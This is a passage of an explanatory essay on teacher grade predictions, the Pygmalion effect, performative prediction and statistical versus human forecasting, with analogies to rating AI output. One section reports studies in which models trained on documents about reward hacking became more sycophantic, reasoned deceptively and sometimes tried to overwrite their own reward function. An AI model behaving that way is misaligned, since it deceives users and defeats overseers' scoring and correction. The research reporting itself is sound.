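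The gender gap was more robust. Maragkou (2025), in *Gender gaps in teacher grades for university admissions*, found that teachers' predictions were between 0.054 and 0.164 of a grade higher for girls than for boys with the same result, a similar background and the same school. Correcting for noise made the gap slightly larger in subjects where girls' results are lower than boys', such as chemistry and mathematics, and smaller in subjects where girls' results are higher, such as geography.

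Maragkou also held constant the pupils' best eight GCSE grades, as a measure of general ability. With this control, girls' advantage almost vanished in three of the five arts and social science subjects but remained in psychology and sociology. In the science group, which included mathematics and economics, the advantage shifted to boys in every subject except physics, where there was no clear gap. Teachers seem to give girls credit for doing well across their subjects. Some of that credit may be justified, because GCSE grades help to predict A-level results.

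Leckie and Maragkou also held GCSE scores constant, yet found that predictions favoured girls. Both findings can be true of the same pupils. Suppose that, among pupils with equal GCSE scores, girls' chemistry results are 0.4 of a grade below boys' and their predictions are 0.25 below. Girls' predictions are then more generous than boys' by 0.15 of a grade, relative to their results. Suppose also that each extra grade in the result goes with only half a grade more in the prediction. Among pupils with equal GCSE scores and equal results, girls' predictions will then be lower than boys' by 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05 of a grade. A claim that teachers favour girls or boys therefore means little unless it states which pupils are being compared.

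### Errors in both directions

Over-estimates and under-estimates can cancel out in an average error, so some researchers count them separately. *Can Teachers and Machines Predict the Long-Run Academic Performance of Young Children?* (Coveney, Kapoor and Webbink, 2025) presents preliminary results from more than 250,000 predictions by Dutch teachers between 1994 and 2005. The teachers predicted which of four secondary tracks each pupil would enter. Their predictions were wrong for 65% of pupils at age 6 and 20% at age 12.

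The over-estimation rate is the share of pupils who did not reach a higher track although the teacher had predicted it, out of all those who did not reach it. The under-estimation rate is the share whose teacher had predicted a lower track, out of all those who did reach the higher one. Coveney and colleagues found large differences by social background:

| | Age 6 | Age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-estimation, better-off native pupils | 19% | 10% |
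| Over-estimation, poorer native pupils and migrants | 10% | 5% |
| Under-estimation, better-off native pupils | 55% | 10% |
| Under-estimation, poorer native pupils and migrants | 75% | 20% |

They interpret this as systematic bias in favour of better-off pupils. The harm to able poorer pupils is real whatever its cause, since at age 12 teachers under-estimated one in five of them. But rates like these can differ even if teachers treat everyone alike. Suppose that 80% of pupils whose work is strong reach the higher track, as do 20% of those whose work is weak, whatever their background. Teachers predict the higher track for every pupil with strong work and for nobody else. In the richer group 70 of 100 pupils do strong work, and in the poorer group 30 do:

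| | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong work, reach the higher track | 56 | 24 |
| Strong work, don't reach it | 14 | 6 |
| Weak work, reach the higher track | 6 | 14 |
| Weak work, don't reach it | 24 | 56 |
| Over-estimation rate | 14/38 = 37% | 6/62 = 10% |
| Under-estimation rate | 6/62 = 10% | 14/38 = 37% |

These teachers apply one rule to everyone and are right about 80% of pupils in each group, yet their error rates differ much more between groups than the Dutch ones do. Grouping the pupils by prediction would show no bias, because 80% of those with a high prediction succeed in both groups. If poorer pupils did better than richer ones with the same prediction, that would be evidence that teachers had underrated them. Coveney and colleagues did not present this comparison.

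The Dutch outcome also depends partly on the teachers' own recommendations, so a pupil whose recommendation was too low may never get the chance to show that it was too low. The age-12 figures therefore probably overstate teachers' accuracy.

### Other explanations for a gap

Even when a gap remains after correcting for noise, its cause is unclear. Some groups may make less predictable progress after the prediction. Leckie and Maragkou mention the stereotype that boys work less steadily and then cram before the exam, which would bring their results closer to optimistic predictions. If teachers predict high on purpose, greater uncertainty about a group's results could also raise its predictions. The teacher in the earlier example minds predicting too low four times as much as predicting too high, and so predicts 0.88 of a grade above the middle of a pupil's possible results, assuming a standard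 deviation of 1.05 grades. For a group with a standard deviation of 1.25 grades, the same teacher would predict 1.05 grades above the middle. The difference of 0.17 of a grade is as large as the adjusted gap between the most and least deprived areas, even though the teacher follows the same rule for everyone.

The exam could be biased too. If its format lowers one group's results by a fifth of a grade, accurate judgments of that group's ability will look a fifth of a grade too high. Lee and Newton consider exam bias less likely than bias in teachers' judgments, because exams leave less room for discretion, but they don't rule it out.

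Groups may also differ in how much an optimistic prediction raises their results. If one group's results rise more, the teacher's predictions for that group will look more accurate, even though the teacher was equally optimistic about everyone.

Teachers can also favour one group without considering which group a pupil belongs to. Erasmus School of Economics reports that Dutch teachers favour pupils who rank high in their class. If poorer pupils have weaker classmates, they will rank higher than equally able richer pupils and get more generous recommendations than their work deserves.

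Leckie and Maragkou think unconscious bias is an unlikely explanation for the A-level pattern, because they would expect it to lower disadvantaged pupils' predictions, which are more generous than other pupils'. But teachers could underrate these pupils' ability and still send higher predictions to help them get into university, and the data would show only the net effect.

### Telling teachers about their own bias

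Measuring teachers' attitudes directly is one way to link a gap to prejudice. *Revealing Stereotypes*, by Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, did this with 1,384 teachers in northern Italy. Immigrant pupils got marks about 0.1 of a point lower, on a scale from 3 to 10, than native pupils with the same score on a blind national test. Each teacher took an Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort names and adjectives on a screen. Teachers score higher for negative stereotypes if they are slower when immigrant names share a side with words like "smart" than when they share one with words like "lazy". Two-thirds of the teachers had scores in the range conventionally called moderate to severe.

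Critics doubt that the test predicts behaviour, and the same teachers' scores on two versions of it correlated at only .28. Still, teachers with higher scores gave lower marks to high-achieving immigrant pupils, while native pupils' marks did not vary with the teacher's score. This pattern is better evidence of prejudice than a gap in marks alone.

Alesina and colleagues then offered 533 of the teachers their own scores by email. Teachers at randomly chosen schools got the offer before they gave their January marks, and the rest got it afterwards. The gap between native and immigrant pupils' marks was 0.35 points smaller among teachers who got the early offer. Immigrant pupils' marks were about 0.2 points higher and native pupils' about 0.15 points lower, and the share of immigrant pupils who failed was 6 percentage points lower.

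The teachers clearly changed their marking, but pupils take the blind test only at the end of the year, so nothing shows whether the January marks became more accurate. The change was also more than three times the original gap of 0.1. That gap came from end-of-year marks, and teachers fail far more pupils in January, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But when Alesina and colleagues converted the effect to the end-of-year pattern, it was still 0.23. In an earlier version of *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2018) warned that the feedback might also affect people who had not been acting in a biased way. Literature teachers' marks had shown no link with their stereotypes, yet informed teachers in both subjects raised immigrants' marks.

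In a second experiment, all 179 teachers received a general message about bias, and about half also learned their own stereotype scores. Three weeks later, each marked ten short tests, with native or immigrant names randomly assigned to identical work. On average, learning their scores didn't change the gap between teachers' marks for native and immigrant names. But it raised marks for immigrant names, relative to native ones, among teachers with strong stereotypes, who had not responded to the general message alone. For teachers with a stereotype score of zero who got only the general message, Alesina and colleagues estimate that immigrant names earned 0.42 of a point *more* than native names for work of the same quality. Every teacher received the general message, so the experiment can't show how they would have marked without it. But the results suggest that a general warning can lead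 fair assessors to favour immigrant names without correcting the most biased assessors.

Giving teachers better evidence about each pupil, such as a test score, may be a safer remedy because it can help correct a mistaken belief about that pupil without requiring teachers to favour a whole group. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) studies Dutch teachers who can raise a pupil's recommendation after a standardised test. Among pupils with provisional recommendations for vocational tracks, test scores prompted upgrades more often for poorer pupils than for richer ones, and the difference was larger still for immigrant pupils. But among pupils who scored below the cut-off, richer ones were more likely to get an upgrade, possibly because their parents pressed for one.

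### What an auditor needs

A developer that suspects its raters of favouring a particular company's model can check most directly by showing the same answer to different raters under different company labels, chosen at random. If the scores differ consistently, the label must be the cause. This check is much easier with AI output than with pupils, because the developer can copy an answer exactly.

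To compare the raters' ordinary scores, the auditor needs a blind criterion, such as scores from experts who cannot see which model wrote each answer. The style may still reveal the model, so the auditor should ask the experts to guess the source and check whether they do better than chance.

The auditor also has to compare answers of the same true quality, but a single expert score is an imperfect measure of true quality. If two experts independently score a sample of answers, the auditor can see how reliable the scores are and correct for the noise. The correction could be large, because with a reliability of 0.6 instead of the Dutch test's 0.88, the false gap would be more than three times as big, all else equal.

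Finally, the auditor should count how often raters accept each model's bad answers and how often they reject its good ones. Those rates will differ between a strong model and a weak one even under a fair rater, so the auditor should also compare answers that received the same rating. If the experts consistently find one model's answers better than another's at the same rating, the raters are underrating the first model.

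## Can an assessor's expectation make itself come true?

A teacher who expects an A from a pupil may set harder work and give more support, and so help the pupil earn the grade that makes the prediction look accurate. Psychologists call this an expectancy effect, a change in someone's performance caused by an assessor's expectation. In schools it is also called the Pygmalion effect, after the experiment that made it famous.

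### The Pygmalion experiment

*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reported an experiment at an elementary school in South San Francisco where Jacobson had been principal. According to *Unfinished Pygmalion*, Snow's critical 1969 review of the book, the children took an ordinary IQ test in May 1964 that their teachers were unlikely to recognise. The teachers believed it was a new "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition", which could supposedly identify pupils about to make an intellectual spurt.

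That autumn each of the 18 class teachers received a list of between one and nine pupils who would bloom during the year. The researchers had picked the names at random, about a fifth of the school. Apart from chance, the listed pupils therefore differed from their classmates only in what their teachers had heard about them. The children took the same kind of test again in January 1965, May 1965 and May 1966, and the main analysis compared the first scores with those from May 1965:

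| Grade | Listed pupils | Their average IQ gain | Other pupils | Their average IQ gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 48 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 47 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 40 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 49 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 26 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 45 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 255 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce an overall difference this large about 2 times in 100. But nearly all of the difference came from 19 children in the first two grades. In grades 3 to 6, the listed pupils' average advantage was only about 0.7 of a point.

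The pattern within the scores was also odd. The test gave separate IQs for verbal ability and reasoning. In reasoning, listed girls gained 17.9 points more than other girls, while listed boys gained 3.9 points less than other boys. Rosenthal then repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two middle-class schools in the Midwest. The listed pupils had no advantage in total IQ, and the reasoning result reversed, with listed boys gaining more than other boys and listed girls less than other girls. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this in a footnote and said they had no ready explanation.

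### The critics and Rosenthal's reply

Robert Thorndike, a testing expert at Columbia University, attacked the IQ scores. The children entering first grade had an average reasoning IQ of 58, and one class averaged 31. If those scores were right, an ordinary school was full of severely disabled children. Thorndike wrote, "When the clock strikes 14, it is time to throw away the clock." The union leader Albert Shanker quoted this line in a newspaper column, *False Research vs. Public Schools* (Albert Shanker Institute, 1971).

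Snow and the statistician Janet Elashoff obtained the original data and found even stranger individual scores. One child's reasoning IQ went from 17 to 148, then 110, then 112. Another child had a verbal IQ of 221 on a test whose norms stopped at 160. The norms had no values below 60, so the lowest scores probably came from small children guessing. The teachers had given the tests themselves, and about a fifth of the pupils had dropped out of the study. In 1971 Elashoff and Snow expanded the criticism into a book, *Pygmalion Reconsidered*, which included responses from Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin.

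Rosenthal replied that a faulty first test would not invalidate the later gains. He was partly right, because the lists were random. Bad scores should have turned up among both listed and unlisted pupils, and a noisy test would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one. But that argument relies on large groups. With only seven listed pupils in first grade, one child whose score rose by 100 points would raise the group's average by 14, almost the whole difference for that grade.

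Randomizing the lists also doesn't resolve another objection. When the researchers later asked the teachers about the lists, the teachers could not remember the names and said they had hardly glanced at the lists. It is hard to see how a teacher's belief about a pupil could add 15 points to the pupil's IQ if the teacher barely held the belief.

### How the estimate shrank

*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined 18 experiments of this kind. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' average IQs divided by the standard deviation of the unlisted pupils' IQs. The average *d* was 0.11, or less than two points on a scale with the usual standard deviation of 15. Five of the effects were statistically significant, and in eight experiments the unlisted pupils did better.

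The average hides a striking pattern. Some experimenters gave teachers the false information before term began, while others waited until the teachers had known their pupils for months:

| Weeks the teacher had known the pupils | Experiments | Average *d* | In IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

The number of weeks teachers had known their pupils accounted for more than half of the variation between experiments, probably because teachers who knew their pupils didn't believe the researchers. In one experiment that began after about 19 weeks, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the listed children to improve. Experimenters who started early also tended to deceive teachers more thoroughly, which may explain some of the pattern. One of them falsified past grades and earlier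 teachers' ratings as well as test scores.

The effect also varied by grade. Where teachers had known the pupils for two weeks or less, it was 0.31 in the first two grades, 0.04 in grades 3 to 6, and 0.25 in grade 7. The rise in grade 7 is evidence against the idea that children simply become harder to influence as they get older. Raudenbush suggests that false information has less effect on teachers once a child has built a reputation over a few years in a school, and that this protection disappears when the child moves to a new school.

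The meta-analysis also tested Thorndike's suspicion that teachers had coached the listed pupils during the final test. Among the experiments with little prior contact, the average effect was 0.34 when the tester knew which pupils were listed and 0.21 when the tester did not, so coaching can't explain the whole effect. But Pellegrini and Hicks varied the tester's knowledge within a single experiment and found an effect only when the tester knew. Raudenbush accepts that their design tests the question better, so coaching may still account for part of the effect.

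Jussim and Harber reviewed the literature in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005) and concluded that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate. Slightly more than a third of the attempts to replicate the original result had found a significant effect. In a later summary, *Teacher Expectations* (2019), Jussim covered studies of expectations that teachers formed on their own, without any deception. The average effect was .17 when all studies counted equally and .07 when larger studies counted for more. The correlation between a study's size and its effect was −.71, as one would expect if small studies are published mainly when they find large effects.

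Critics and advocates disagree less than their tone suggests about how much teachers' expectations affect students' IQ. Jussim notes in *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* that critics put the effect at zero, while advocates have never consistently shown a correlation much above .2.

### Why other studies find more

Other reviews give much larger figures. *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk, 2018) lists estimates of *d* that include 0.11 from Raudenbush, 0.43 from a 2009 synthesis by John Hattie, and 0.70 from a 1978 review by Rosenthal and Rubin. The estimates differ partly because they measure different outcomes. IQ is meant to be stable and hard to teach, whereas a teacher who gives a pupil more attention can easily affect how much arithmetic the pupil learns or how often the two of them talk.

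*The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reports the largest recent figures. It reviews research comparing contrasting kinds of teacher, such as those who expect big gains from the whole class and those who expect little from anyone. The average differences in pupils' outcomes were between 0.85 and 0.92. But the two kinds of teacher differ in much more than their expectations. According to the review, high-expectation teachers explain more carefully, ask better questions and manage their classes better, while low-expectation teachers "were not effective teachers". Good teaching might produce much of the difference regardless of expectations, and teachers whose classes always do well have good reason to expect more.

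Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, tried to isolate the effect of teachers' expectations in ordinary schools. In North Carolina, teachers rated each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale just after the state test, before anyone knew the scores. Hill and Jones used each teacher's ratings from other years to estimate how optimistic that teacher was, then followed individual pupils as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised a pupil's score by about 0.07 of a standard deviation, but the gain generally did not last into later years. As a check, they also tested the optimism of pupils' future teachers, which could not have affected current scores, and found no effect. The method still assumes that optimistic teachers don't raise scores in some other way.

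*Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) studied a more distant outcome, college completion. Two teachers of the same American tenth-grader each stated how far they expected the pupil to go in education. The paper treated differences between their answers as roughly random, and estimated that raising a teacher's expectation by 10% raised the chance of completing college by 1.2%. For instance, if a teacher's estimate rose from 50% to 55%, a pupil with a 45% chance would end up with about 45.5%. The effect is small per point of expectation, but a degree matters more than a few marks on a test, and many pupils have teachers who expect too little. The main weakness is that one teacher may know something about the pupil that the other does not.

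Researchers have also asked pupils what their teachers seem to expect. In American data on 16,176 pupils, those whose classmates thought the teacher believed in their potential went on to make larger gains in mathematics. The link was about as strong as that for family background or the quality of instruction. A companion analysis followed scores for up to three years in 188 classes to which teachers had been randomly assigned. Random assignment prevents the most promising pupils from being matched with the most encouraging teachers, but it does not separate the effect of a teacher's encouragement from that of everything else the teacher does well.

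Set side by side, the estimates tend to grow as the comparison takes in more than the expectation itself:

| Source | What the comparison changes | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raudenbush | A false tip about random pupils | IQ | *d* = 0.11 |
| Hill and Jones | A teacher who tends to be more optimistic | State tests | 0.07 SD per level |
| De Boer and colleagues, in Timmermans and colleagues | Programmes that train teachers to expect more | Achievement | 0.30 SD |
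| Rubie-Davies and Hattie | A different kind of teacher | Various | *d* = 0.85 to 0.92 |

The larger figures may be useful for improving a school, since better teaching is welcome whatever its source, but measuring how much a prediction affects the outcome used to check it requires the smaller ones.

### How influence passes for accuracy

A simple model shows what that contamination does. Let T be the result a pupil would get if the teacher's expectation were exactly right, and E the result the teacher expects. The expectation then closes a share γ (gamma) of the gap between them:

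outcome = T + γ × (E − T)

Suppose a pupil would score 60 without the teacher's influence (T = 60), the teacher expects 70, and γ is 0.1, so the expectation closes a tenth of the gap. The pupil then scores 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 61. The teacher misjudged the pupil by 10 marks, but the visible error, the difference between the prediction and the exam result, is only 9. If γ were 0.5, the pupil would score 65 and the visible error would be 5. In general, the visible error is (1 − γ) times the true error, so teachers look more accurate the more they influence results. If the teacher expects 50 instead and γ is 0.1, the pupil scores 59. The expectation has lowered the pupil's mark, but the visible error is again 9, so the teacher looks just as accurate.

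A γ of 0.1 is a reasonable guess. The college example implies a value close to this, and so does the North Carolina result if one level on the teachers' scale is somewhat less than a standard deviation of attainment. At that value, the average over-prediction of 0.84 of a grade at A-level would understate the true misjudgment, which would be 0.84 / 0.9 = 0.93 of a grade.

The model also shows how much of teachers' apparent accuracy could come from their influence on pupils. If teachers knew nothing and their expectations were random, with the same spread as pupils' true levels, a γ of 0.1 would still make those expectations correlate with the outcomes, but only at .11. To reach Kaufmann's average of .58 by influence alone, γ would have to be about 0.42, far above the estimates from better-designed studies. Most of teachers' accuracy is therefore real, as Jussim and Harber argued.

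Hiding a prediction from the pupil would not remove the effect, because the teacher still holds the expectation while teaching the pupil. A cleaner check would use predictions from someone who sees the pupil's work but never meets the pupil or the teacher, and who keeps the predictions secret until the results are out.

### Statistical models can do it too

When people act on a statistical model's forecast, they can change the outcome it was meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. When the bank checks its records, the model seems to have been right.

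In ordinary machine learning, developers fit a model to data and assume that new cases will come from the same source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model in use. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the data change little enough when the model changes and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

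Retraining corrects a model's error faster when the forecast has only a weak effect on the result. For the pupil with a true level of 60, if γ is 0.1, a forecast of 70 leads to a result of 61. Retrained on that result, the model forecasts 61 and the pupil gets 60.1. After another round, the pupil gets 60.01. Each retraining removes nine-tenths of the remaining error, whereas with a γ of 0.9 it would remove only a tenth.

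Retraining fails when a forecast triggers an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose a school puts pupils in the top class if the model forecasts a score of 65 or more, and a certain pupil would score 68 in the top class and 60 in the other. A forecast of 68 would put the pupil in the top class and a forecast of 60 would keep the pupil out, so either forecast would come true. Since both would have zero error, retraining can't reveal that the forecast of 60 lowers the pupil's score by eight marks. The school could find out only by occasionally placing pupils against the forecast, ideally at random.

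### When raters know who wrote the text

In AI oversight, a rater's expectation can change the score they give, or it can change the system itself. Only a change in the system resembles the Pygmalion effect, in which a teacher's expectations affect how well students do and therefore their exam results. A rater who has heard that a finished answer comes from a weak model may underrate it, but the answer stays the same, so someone who scores it blind can still detect the mistake.

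It is well documented that assessors' expectations can change the scores they give. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 language models judge passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in many styles, along with versions by GPT-4. Some raters saw the texts without labels, some with correct labels and some with the labels swapped. A human label shifted preferences in a text's favour by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among the models, so replacing the human raters with AI raters would have made this bias two and a half times as large.

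In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models judge 4,800 short statements on contested topics, with and without a stated author. Without a stated author, the models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The models agreed less with the same statements when the researchers attributed them to a Chinese person, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

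Labels probably matter most when raters have little else to go on. In 60 experiments on how people evaluate children, a diagnosis such as a learning disorder lowered ratings by 0.42 of a standard deviation on average, but by 1.26 when it was the only information raters had. This fits Raudenbush's finding that false tips about a pupil don't sway teachers who already know the pupil. A rater who can check a short calculation has little use for the author's name, but one faced with 40 pages of unfamiliar code may rely on it heavily. Developers most need sound judgments on long outputs like these. In either case, a developer can usually prevent the problem with little effort by removing the author's name before anyone rates the output.

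If developers train a system on biased scores, the scores can change it, because the system learns to produce what raters score highly. But that change happens through the reward, and it would happen in the same way if the bias had nothing to do with expectations.

### When descriptions of AI become training data

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or rebel. If a model learns from this text how an AI behaves, and then answers as an AI, it could make the descriptions true by behaving as they predict.

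Anthropic researchers tested a narrow version of this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers wrote two sets of artificial documents, one saying that Anthropic's model Claude was prone to reward hacking and the other saying that it didn't do it. Neither set contained examples of how to reward hack. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite their own reward function. Further training with developers' usual methods removed the most serious behaviour.

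In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse on the researchers' tests, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training in how to be a helpful assistant weakened both effects without removing them.

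These experiments can be controlled more tightly than the classroom ones, because researchers can train several copies of a model from the same starting point and change only the text. But they resemble the classroom only in part. Rosenthal thought that teachers treated the listed pupils differently, for example by being warmer or by setting them harder material, and that the pupils responded. The model instead learns directly from the descriptions, which may not express anyone's expectation. A novelist can write about a murderous computer, for example, without expecting real computers to behave that way.

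The sizes of the effects are not comparable either. Teachers in the Pygmalion experiments received a few names on a list and had many other sources of information about their pupils, whereas Tice and colleagues controlled everything their models read. Their result shows that descriptions can shape a model's behaviour, but the effect of a single critical article or safety report among trillions of words could be far too small to measure. It also suggests that developers worried about this effect could add accounts of AI behaving well to the training data, without having to stop people from writing about the risks.

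## Do statistical models predict pupils' results better than teachers?

A university that distrusted teachers' forecasts could replace them with a formula that predicts A-level grades from GCSE grades. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) traces psychologists' debate about such replacements to Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book reviewed 20 studies and concluded that fixed formulas (statistical prediction) led to better decisions than people weighing the evidence in their heads (clinical prediction).

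In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate than human predictions on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two methods were similarly accurate or people did better.

Most of the formulas are simple linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even crude weights are often good enough. His earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that models with random weights predicted better than real judges, provided that each input counted in the right direction. The exact weights matter little because good predictors tend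 to rise and fall together. If two GCSE grades vary equally and correlate at .5, a score that counts them equally will correlate at .98 with a score that counts one of them double, so the two scores will rank pupils almost identically.

*Science of Political Science Graduate Admissions*, an account of admissions at Harvard, quotes Dawes's 1982 conclusion that no study had shown clinical judgment to be superior to a statistical formula when both used "the same codable input variables". But a person who knows something that the formula leaves out may do better. Meehl gave the example of a formula that accurately predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.

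Sometimes neither professionals nor models are clearly more accurate. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves and were right for 63% of them. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right for 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The therapists' confidence had no detectable link with their accuracy. According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, many general reviews mix finance, medicine, psychology and education, which makes it hard to apply their averages to any one profession.

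Meehl also distinguished between gathering information and combining it. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd call this distinction crucial. A teacher may be the only person who notices that a pupil has stopped doing homework, and still be worse than a formula at weighing that fact against the pupil's GCSE grades.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

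Researchers usually fit a model to pupils' results, but they can also fit one to a teacher's past predictions. These models often predict better than the people they imitate, even though those people make mistakes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the method as translating an expert's rules into a model that applies them consistently.

The lens model equation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose a teacher predicts the results of many pupils, and researchers have recorded a few cues about each pupil, such as GCSE grades and attendance. They fit one regression that predicts the results from the cues, and another that predicts the teacher's predictions from the same cues. The teacher's accuracy, measured as the correlation between predictions and results, is then exactly:

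accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- Re is the correlation between the results and the regression that forecasts them. It measures how much the cues reveal about the results.
- Rs is the correlation between the teacher's predictions and the regression that imitates them. It is 1 if the teacher follows the same linear rule for every pupil.
- G is the correlation between the forecasts of the two regressions. It is 1 if the teacher weighs the cues in the right proportions.
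- C is the correlation between the parts of the results and of the predictions that the regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the teacher's departures from the usual rule tend to be right, for instance because the teacher knows that a pupil has been ill.

If Re is .7, Rs is .8, G is .9 and C is .1, the teacher's accuracy is:

.9 × .7 × .8 + .1 × √(.51 × .36) = .504 + .043 ≈ .55

A model of this teacher applies the teacher's rule without lapses, so Rs becomes 1 and the term with C disappears. A model fitted to the results also has the right weights, so G becomes 1 as well:

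| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | .55 |
| Model of the teacher (G × Re) | .63 |
| Model of the results (Re) | .70 |

The model of the teacher removes inconsistency but keeps the teacher's systematic bias. If the teacher gives attendance too much weight, the model will do so for every pupil, and G stays at .9. Like any correlation, the equation also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A regression reproduces the average of the data it is fitted to, so a model of England's A-level teachers would over-predict by the same average of 0.84 of a grade as they do.

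A reward model is a model of a judge in this sense. It can average out the raters' occasional mistakes, but it will also learn any preference they share, such as one for longer answers.

Kaufmann and Wittmann measured the gain from replacing judges with statistical models of their own judgments in 52 tasks from 35 studies. The models did better in 42 tasks, and the correlation with the outcome rose by .07 on average. The gain was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, too small to distinguish from zero. When 20 teachers judged kindergarten children's reading comprehension from written profiles, the gain was .04. When 98 psychology students forecast the first-year grades of graduate students, it was .17. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems, which was possible for 31 of the studies, raised the average gain to .23.

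Most of these judges worked from written profiles, so they had little chance to use information the model lacked. That may also explain why judgments in the education tasks correlated only .51 with the criterion, according to Kaufmann, against averages of .63 and .65 in two broader reviews of teachers' judgments. In a real classroom, a low Rs does not necessarily mean that the teacher is inconsistent, because the teacher may be using information that nobody has recorded as a cue. A model of the teacher would leave that information out.

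### GCSE grades against teachers' forecasts

*Grade expectations* provides the most direct test for A-levels, covering 238,898 pupils who took the exams in 2008. For each subject, the researchers fitted a model that used GCSE grades to estimate a pupil's chance of getting each A-level grade, and took the most likely grade as the forecast. They then added up the grades in each pupil's best three subjects. The forecast total was exactly right for 27% of pupils with these models and 26% with a random forest of 2,000 trees per subject, compared with 16% for the teachers in Wyness's data.

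More information about the pupils barely improved the predictions. Adding gender, ethnicity, family background and type of school left accuracy at 27%, and adding test scores from age 11 made almost no difference. Accuracy rose to about one in three among pupils who had taken all three subjects at GCSE. But these pupils had better results, and top grades are easier to forecast because there are few or no higher grades to predict by mistake. Among all pupils who achieved AAB or better, the model got 55% of totals right.

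The gap of 10 or 11 percentage points between the models and the teachers is a poor guide to who forecasts better. The model had an advantage because its pupils sat their exams before the A* existed, so there were fewer possible grades and an exact prediction was more likely. The teachers had an advantage because they made predictions only for university applicants, while the model covered everyone who took A-levels. *Grade expectations* acknowledges both differences.

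The teachers' optimism matters more. On single grades, the model was right just under half the time. Teachers were right about half the time in two earlier studies that *Grade expectations* cites, one of them on the 2009 admissions round, when the grade scale was still the same. The model's advantage therefore shows up mainly in the totals. A total is right if all three forecasts are right, or if one is right, one is too high and one is too low, so that the errors cancel. Suppose that the model and the teacher each get half of all grades right and miss the rest by one grade, but the teacher's misses are nearly all too high:

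| | Too high | Right | Too low | Three-subject total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30% | 50% | 20% | .5³ + 6 × .5 × .30 × .20 = 30.5% |
| Teacher | 43% | 50% | 7% | .5³ + 6 × .5 × .43 × .07 = 21.5% |

The percentages are close to the real ones, although the calculation assumes that errors in different subjects are independent. The direction of the errors alone produces a nine-point gap.

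It would be fairer to compare the model with the teachers' forecasts after correcting them for optimism. Nobody scored those corrected forecasts, but Wyness's figures allow a rough estimate. In that data, 45% of applicants finished either one or two grades below their predicted total. At least half of them, or 22.5% of all applicants, must have missed by the more common of those two amounts. Subtracting that amount from every predicted total would therefore have made at least 22.5% of the forecasts exactly right, closing more than half of the gap between the teachers and the model. A correction that varied with the predicted grade might close more of it. The model's performance is still impressive, since it used no information about what the pupils had done after age 16.

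The model also underpredicted some groups more often than others. Among pupils who achieved AAB or better, its forecasts were at least two grades too low for 23% of those at non-selective state schools, but for 11% of those at grammar and private schools. Poorer pupils accounted for most of the difference. Murphy and Wyness had found a similar pattern in teachers' predictions, which added to concerns about teacher bias. But this model used only GCSE grades and had no information about a pupil's school or family, so prejudice against either can't explain its errors.

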